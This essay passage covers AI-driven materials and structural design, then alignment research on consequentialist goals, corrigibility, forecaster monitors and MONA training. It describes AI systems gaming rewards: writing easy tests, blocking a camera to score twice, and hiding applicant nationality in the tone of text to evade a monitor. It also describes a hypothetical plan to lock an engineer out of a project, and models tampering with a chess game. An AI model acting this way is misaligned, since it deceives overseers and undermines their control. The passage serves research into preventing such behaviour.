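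One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how this happened. If its magnesium and nickel atoms had been ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but it didn't. The pattern instead matched an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The repeat distance in such crystals changes in proportion to the mix, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's structure repeated every 4.203 ångströms, which corresponds to about three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom, as in the target.

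X-rays can't always show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the two forms of a compound containing both elements look nearly the same. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony was probably a variant of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

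Ceder replied on LinkedIn to the early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi (2026) in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. Independent experts reviewed the new analysis.

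Szymanski and colleagues corrected their paper but still disagree with their critics about what the lab achieved, partly because the two sides define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, so the mixed crystal of magnesium and nickel oxides counts. For Leeman and colleagues, most of the compounds would have been new only because of their ordering, so a disordered version is a known material. The corrected paper supports the claim that the robots can usually make a compound with the intended composition, though often with a good deal of by-product, but it no longer supports the claim that they discovered dozens of materials.

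The lab also used absence from a database as a proxy for novelty. A search for compounds missing from a database will find new ones, but also known ones that the database leaves out or can't represent. This happened again with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures. As a demonstration, its developers had a laboratory make one of its proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it was a known disordered compound and was in MatterGen's own training data. The developers had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. One sample can't establish a pattern, but a shortfall is what one would expect from the optimiser's curse.

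### What helps, and by how much

Designers can penalise uncertain predictions. Suppose true resistances again vary around 270 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN. A conventional design scores 295 kN, with an error of about 5 kN because engineers have tested many like it. An unusual one scores 310 kN, with an error of about 20 kN. The formula for correcting scores gives w = 0.8 for the conventional design and 0.2 for the unusual one. The corrected estimates are therefore 290 and 278 kN, which makes the conventional design the better choice despite its lower score.

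To do this, a system needs a measure of its own uncertainty. One common approach is to train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this approach on language models that choose among many possible answers. Using the lowest of several predicted scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, practically eliminated the harm from choosing too aggressively and improved results by up to 70%. However, they measured true quality with a larger model rather than a physical outcome. Predictors trained on the same data can also agree and all be wrong. For example, several copies of the A-Lab's software would all have lacked disordered structures.

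A second simulator with independent errors can show how much of a score is exaggeration, provided the search doesn't use it. If the best of the 1,000 equally weak designs appears to have 302 kN, the second simulator will give about 270 kN on average. If the system instead maximises the average of the two simulators' scores, the winner will appear to have about 293 kN. PE-Loop's pass rate fell similarly when its developers tested the building designs with earthquake records not used in the search. The lower rate is the better guide to a new earthquake, although both rates depend on the physics engine.

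Physical tests between rounds add information that no simulator has. In the case where the 1,000 designs vary in quality, the winner's real resistance is about 293 kN. If engineers built the critical member from each of the ten highest-scoring designs and measured its resistance to within about 2 kN, they could expect to find one with about 300 kN, which would just meet the Eurocode target for a new bridge. The measured figure would be less than 1 kN too high, but these tests would not show how the steel will rust.

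The A-Lab provides a real measurement of this kind. After trying its initial recipes, it used the results of earlier reactions to choose new ones, and found better recipes for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. Those figures depend on the X-ray analysis, and repeating the experiments did not correct that analysis's failure to detect disorder.

Another remedy is to let the check report that it can't decide. *Dara*, by Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the A-Lab, describes a program that tries every combination of compounds that could plausibly explain an X-ray pattern. If several fit, the program lists them, and an expert chooses one or runs another kind of test. This addresses one of the main complaints about the A-Lab, that it looked for evidence of its target without ruling out known alternatives. However, this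 approach gives up some of the speed that made the lab attractive.

### AI in reactor and structural design today

The nuclear industry uses AI more for paperwork than for design. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft AI system to draft the engineering and safety reports that developers need for permits and licences. The system assembles the reports from existing documents, and engineers then check them. An error in a report could mislead a regulator, but the system does not optimise reactor designs against a proxy.

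Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Transformational Challenge Reactor programme, which began in 2019, used AI to help shape the cooling channels of a reactor core it planned to 3D-print. Printing can make curved channels that drilling can't, which gives a search far more designs to compare. The laboratory printed and tested components but never built the reactor, so nobody knows how the core would have performed.

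Regulators have not written a separate standard of success for AI-generated designs. The American rules on reactor quality require someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design, for example by a different calculation or by testing a prototype under the most adverse conditions. Applicants are also responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whatever software they used. In September 2024 the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators jointly recommended judging each use of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious a failure would be. A program that searches old documents would therefore need much less scrutiny than one that controls a coolant pump.

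Engineers already routinely use automated search to design structures and machine parts. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland gives commercial AI software the loads on a part and the points where it must attach, and the software produces a light, bone-like shape. NASA reported in 2023 that some of these parts weighed up to two-thirds less than conventional ones. McClelland warned that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin, as one would expect from a search that rewards low weight. Engineers analyse each part with separate software before using it.

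No bridge or reactor designed by a modern AI system has been in service long enough to test a 50-year requirement, because the systems are only a few years old. Older kinds of automated design have a longer record. In 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites carried antennas that a program had designed by simulated evolution. Engineers built and measured them before launch, and the antennas worked in orbit, but the mission lasted only about three months.

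Airbus provides a longer test. Its engineers used optimisation software to find efficient shapes for ribs in the front edge of the A380's wings, then turned the results into parts that a factory could make. The aircraft entered service in 2007, so some of those ribs have had many years of use. This is good evidence for Airbus's combination of optimisation, engineering judgement, testing and regular inspection, but much weaker evidence for a bridge that an AI system designs alone.

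## Does a task about the future give the AI a goal about the future?

A task about the future does not necessarily give the AI a goal about the future. An AI system can help design a bridge that has to last until 2076 without itself aiming for any state of the world in 2076, if people or other programs do the forecasting. Barnett and Gillen argue that this stops being possible for the hardest projects, because nobody can foresee the obstacles, and a system that overcomes them has to aim at the result. Their argument is strong for a system that runs a whole project alone, but much weaker for one that answers narrower questions. The training experiments relevant to their argument have so far used small, artificial tasks.

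### Goals and constraints as formulas

Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if someone could judge success entirely from the future state of the world, without knowing what led to it. They express this with mutual information (MI), which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(actions; goal met | future state) ≤ ε

The vertical bar means "given that we already know", and ε is a small number. So once an observer knows the future state, the system's earlier actions add almost no information about whether it met the goal.

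Suppose a designer tosses a coin to choose between a steel footbridge, which has a 90% chance of being safe in 2076, and a plastic one, which has a 60% chance. In 2026, learning which design the coin picked provides about 0.09 bits of information about whether the bridge will be safe. Once inspectors find in 2076 that the bridge is safe, learning which design was picked adds nothing, because they already know that the bridge met the goal.

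A constraint on actions works the other way round. "Never falsify a test certificate" is an example, and the formula becomes

MI(future state; constraint kept | actions, early states) ≤ ε

Anyone with a full record of what the designer did in 2026 can tell whether the certificates were honest without the inspectors' report from 2076. The report can't replace the record, either. If half of all designers falsify certificates and this doesn't affect their bridges, someone who knows only that a bridge is safe has learned nothing about its designer's honesty.

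Barnett and Gillen note that the first formula works better if the future state includes only facts relevant to the goal. If the state included the town's 2076 archive, which would contain the record of 2026, nearly every constraint would look like a goal about the future. Most real tasks combine the two types, as in "a safe bridge in 2076, with honest certificates".

The formula classifies goals but doesn't show which goal a trained system has. It also applies to tasks that have nothing to do with the physical future. A complete Lean proof is a success however the system found it, so "this file contains a proof of the statement" is a consequentialist goal too. Whether such a goal is worrying depends on how much of the world the future state covers.

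### Why unforeseen obstacles call for planning

Barnett and Gillen's inference starts from the number of things that can go wrong. If a project has 30 possible obstacles, each of which may or may not arise, there are more than a billion combinations. Nobody could work out a response to each one in advance. A system needs far less computing if it waits until an obstacle appears and then looks for a way round it. Stored responses also fail when nobody anticipated that kind of obstacle. To find a new response, the system needs a way to recognise which actions lead to success, so it must represent the outcome and predict what its actions will do.

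They claim only that such a system will behave approximately as if it were pursuing the outcome. For example, a walking robot might recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall, so it would pursue its goal despite some obstacles but not others.

Gillen once thought that AI could do research without this kind of planning. He explains in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that people found language models useful even though the models didn't seem to choose actions by modelling their outcomes. He writes that he was wrong to assume this would still be true of future models capable of research. He now thinks an AI can only succeed despite new obstacles if it has a model of why actions lead to outcomes.

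"Only" is too strong in general. A thermostat keeps a room warm through cold nights and open windows without a model of either, because every disturbance affects the same temperature reading and calls for the same response. Natural selection has overcome very varied obstacles without representing any outcome, but it took enormous numbers of failures. Neither method would work for a fusion rocket, because the obstacles differ in kind and each failure could destroy a rocket.

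But the argument doesn't determine how large an outcome the system must represent. To deal with brittle steel, it might need to represent only "a tank wall that holds this pressure", not "a working rocket in 2040". The more of the project it handles without help, the more of the final result it has to represent.

### Simplicity against generalisation

The critic in the 2024 exchange expected training to keep a system focused on the problem it was given. If a system can solve a problem without predicting what will happen to its answer, those predictions are extra work that earns no reward. A chess program that used computing time on its electricity supply would have less left for the board and would lose to one that didn't. The critic expected the same of scientific problems, as long as developers scored the answers and not their consequences.

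Gillen didn't see why the narrower approach would be simpler. He also thought generalisation mattered much more than the amount of computation. A system is useful for research only if it can handle obstacles that weren't in its training, and a shortcut that matched "the rocket works" on the training problems may not match it on a new one.

Barnett added that modern language models learn about the world from a large part of the internet before anyone trains them for engineering. Even a mathematics textbook contains facts about the people who wrote it. The critic replied that knowing about the world doesn't lead to wanting something from it. The critic made an exception for systems that modify themselves, because a slight preference about the world could reinforce itself in such systems.

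Both arguments are incomplete. Gillen's argument covers predictions about the steel but not about the town council. The critic's argument holds only if the effects of an output don't change its reward, a condition that developers could easily break without noticing. If engineers score the designs by reading them, a system can earn more reward by making a weak design look convincing. If a task has several steps and training adds up the rewards, a system can earn more by making its later steps easier to score well on. In both cases, training favours outputs whose effects raise the reward.

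Evidence from closed tasks is mixed. AI systems have contributed to results on the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of Barnett and Gillen's examples. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked with the company's Claude model to write it in 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it. A commenter on Barnett and Gillen's report thought this counted against their focus on novel science, since the AI systems had apparently behaved well. It does count against the idea that long, unpredictable work always produces goals about the world. But Gillen had already made an exception for formal theorem-proving, and good behaviour on a proof is weak evidence of how a system would behave on a rocket project. AI systems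 can also attend to things outside a closed task. Language models have tampered with a chess game, and in August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, found agents that seemed interested in how their evaluation was scored.

### Splitting up the designer's job

The critic's distinction between designing a rocket and building one is hard to maintain if, as Barnett and Gillen say, the designer must also test steel and deal with suppliers. But this work can be divided. For a footbridge, an AI system can propose a deck, a separate program can calculate the stresses, a technician can pull steel samples apart in a testing machine, and a purchasing manager can talk to the supplier.

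Suppose the steel turns out to be 10% weaker than the supplier promised. The town's project manager can find another supplier or ask the AI system to redesign the deck for the weaker steel. If she asks for a redesign, the system receives a new problem that specifies the lower strength, and it doesn't have to predict what the supplier will do. Someone still has to aim for a finished bridge, but that can be the manager.

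Some parts are harder to separate. A technician can run a test without knowing its purpose, but whoever chooses the test must know which uncertainty matters most to the design. A negotiator needs to know which design requirements can be relaxed in return for a lower price. Coordination is the hardest part to hand over safely, because an AI project manager would have to represent the finished bridge and plan towards it, which is what the split was meant to avoid.

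Splitting the work also limits its speed. Barnett and Gillen consider systems that make research about 30 times faster, which leaves people with roughly 3% of the work. If testing, purchasing and approval took 10% of the original time and people still did them at the old pace, the project could go at most 10 times as fast, however quickly the AI system worked. That would be a very large gain for a bridge or a reactor, but a competitor who let one system do everything might go faster still. Barnett and Gillen don't assume that an AI system will handle purchasing, though they expect economic pressure to lead people to use such systems for more tasks.

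They also think a system doing new science will have to direct its own learning, because it can't know at the start which facts and skills it will need. Engineers can supply most of these from textbooks for a footbridge, but for a fusion rocket, people would have to choose each experiment themselves or at least understand why the system proposed it.

### Preferences about more than the result

A system that plans towards a result could also have other preferences. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, proposes this as a way to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people switch them off or change their goals. Corrigibility is hard to achieve in a system whose only preferences are about the future state of the world, because switching it off usually prevents it from bringing that state about.

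In Byrnes's sketch, the system gives each plan one score for achieving the result and another for whether "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the two. His example is a system that makes paperclips, but the idea also applies to the footbridge. Suppose one plan locks the town's engineer out of the project to finish early, while another waits for her approval:

| | Score for the bridge | Score for control | Equal weights | Control counts for 10% |
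|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock her out | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Wait for approval | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The system waits when the weights are equal, but locks her out when control gets only 10% of the weight. A commenter asked whether a weight large enough to keep such a system safe would also make it useless.

Byrnes distinguishes "the humans will remain in control" from "the humans will wind up in control". A system that took over the town in 2026 and handed it back in 2076 would satisfy only the second. The first also depends on what happens while the system carries out its plan, so nobody can judge it from the final state alone.

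The same commenter objected that wanting people to remain in control is itself a preference about the future, since it means wanting them to be in control at every later moment. This is partly a matter of definition, because Barnett and Gillen's first formula uses a short stretch of time after the actions, and a preference about the whole period doesn't fit it neatly. But the objection also matters in practice, because a system that selects plans for their effect on human control has a reason to influence people. Another commenter gave the example of a preference that the system turn off whenever someone presses the off switch. The system could satisfy this by making sure that nobody ever wants to press it. People want the switch to work if they press it, which, like a footbridge's strength, is about what would happen if it were tested.

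Barnett and Gillen also allow for mixtures of goals and constraints, but they doubt that simple constraints still work when a system searches hard for ways around them. A system that must never state a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better constraint would forbid making the listener's beliefs less accurate, but the accuracy of those beliefs is itself an outcome.

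Byrnes says that how a system would learn a concept such as human control, and apply it in unfamiliar situations, is a hard and open question. He also "wouldn't bet [his] life" that this concept is exactly what people want. He offered the sketch as a reply to the claim that the approach could never work, not as a finished plan. In a later comment, he said he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

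### A forecaster with no project of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a system with no goals about the world. One part of it generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing what those theories predict. One proposed use is to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a plan will cause harm and blocking the plan if that probability is too high.

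Suppose another AI system wants to replace the footbridge's bolts while people are still crossing. The forecaster gives 90% probability to a theory on which the work has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 5%. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

or about 0.6%. If the town allows at most 0.1%, the check blocks the plan. The less likely theory contributes most of the estimated risk, so a forecaster that used only its favourite theory would have let the work go ahead.

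This task is about the future, but it doesn't require the AI to prefer one future over another. Developers would train it to give probabilities that fit the evidence, just as a weather forecaster tries to predict rain without trying to cause it. Unlike a forecast of rain, though, the AI's answer can change the outcome by affecting what people do. If developers rewarded the AI whenever its forecasts came true, it could earn more reward by making self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers can reduce this risk by training it on events that have already happened and asking it what would follow if the plan went ahead regardless of its answer.

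People can also turn a forecaster into part of an agent. If a program generates a million plans and carries out the one with the best forecast, the combined system aims at a result even though the forecaster doesn't. The system would also tend to pick plans whose risks the forecaster underestimated, for the same reason that the best-scoring bridge design tends to be weaker than its score suggests. This problem is much smaller when the forecaster only approves or rejects a few plans written by people.

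Gillen's argument about obstacles applies here too. A forecaster can predict whether a proposed rocket will explode, but someone still has to invent the rocket. The 2025 paper proposed a research plan, so it doesn't show how much invention such a system could support.

### Rewarding each step by today's judgement

Developers can also change how far ahead the training signal looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole task, so an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action gets credit only for its own reward:

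reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without observing what happens next. Because the overseer considers the action's future effects, the training procedure doesn't need to account for them.

Suppose an AI system first writes load tests for a footbridge and then designs a bridge to pass them:

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the design | Total |
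|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA favours demanding tests because it doesn't count the design's reward towards the first step, where the engineer scored demanding tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8. This works even if the engineer never suspected that easy tests could be a trick.

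Farquhar and colleagues ran a software version of this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and code that passed them without solving the whole problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model was already good at programming, the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. They think this affected what it learned.

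In their second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Given identical finances, it wrote that a Welsh applicant's debts were very low compared with her income but that an English applicant had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without information about nationality.

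In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and score twice. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the first and 1.80 for the second. Agents trained to optimize only one step ahead did what the researchers intended, while agents trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but there was still a horizon at which they did it without blocking the camera.

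These experiments support part of the critic's case. Whether a system learned to exploit the later effects of its actions depended on whether training rewarded it for those effects. All three tasks could still require work whose benefits came later, because the approval reflected those benefits.

### Approval that depends on results

The protection failed when the approval depended on what actually happened next. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a fixed copy of a model and based the approval on a score of that model's decision. The system being trained again hid nationality in the summary's tone, and the fixed model detected it.

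They describe several ways to produce approval. In the safest and most restrictive, an overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. An overseer can instead judge whether a step looks useful for whatever the system might do next, which allows more ambitious plans. A prediction market could be better informed, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and bid up the summary because the trick would work. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

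This conflicts with the lesson of the previous kinds of check, where real results were more trustworthy than predictions. A developer who scored a design system on how well its bridges held up would have a more accurate signal, but would also reward anything the system did to influence the later measurements. Engineers can still use what they learn from old bridges to judge a new design, but feeding the new bridge's own results back into the reward for designing it would give up some of MONA's protection.

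In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the grid task with approval that a program had learned. In the data released with the original work, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games by blocking the camera and scoring twice. Agents trained with MONA never did this, and they behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath's best learned approval also led to no observed cheating, but agents did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training could have produced either more competent agents or more cheating.

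MONA also has a drawback when the approval is good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved the move, so a system trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned it. Similarly, an AI that designs bridges could miss an excellent but unfamiliar design. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and developed it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

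MONA also doesn't guarantee what goals a system will have. It removes one incentive from training, but a system might still pick up long-term goals from elsewhere, such as the text it learned from. And it doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. This matters for a footbridge, because a complete set of drawings can be a single step whose effects last for 50 years. If the drawings contain a weak joint that looks sound, the engineer will approve it under MONA as readily as under any other method. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so the town might ask for the foundations, the deck and the joints separately, and have an engineer check each before the system continues.
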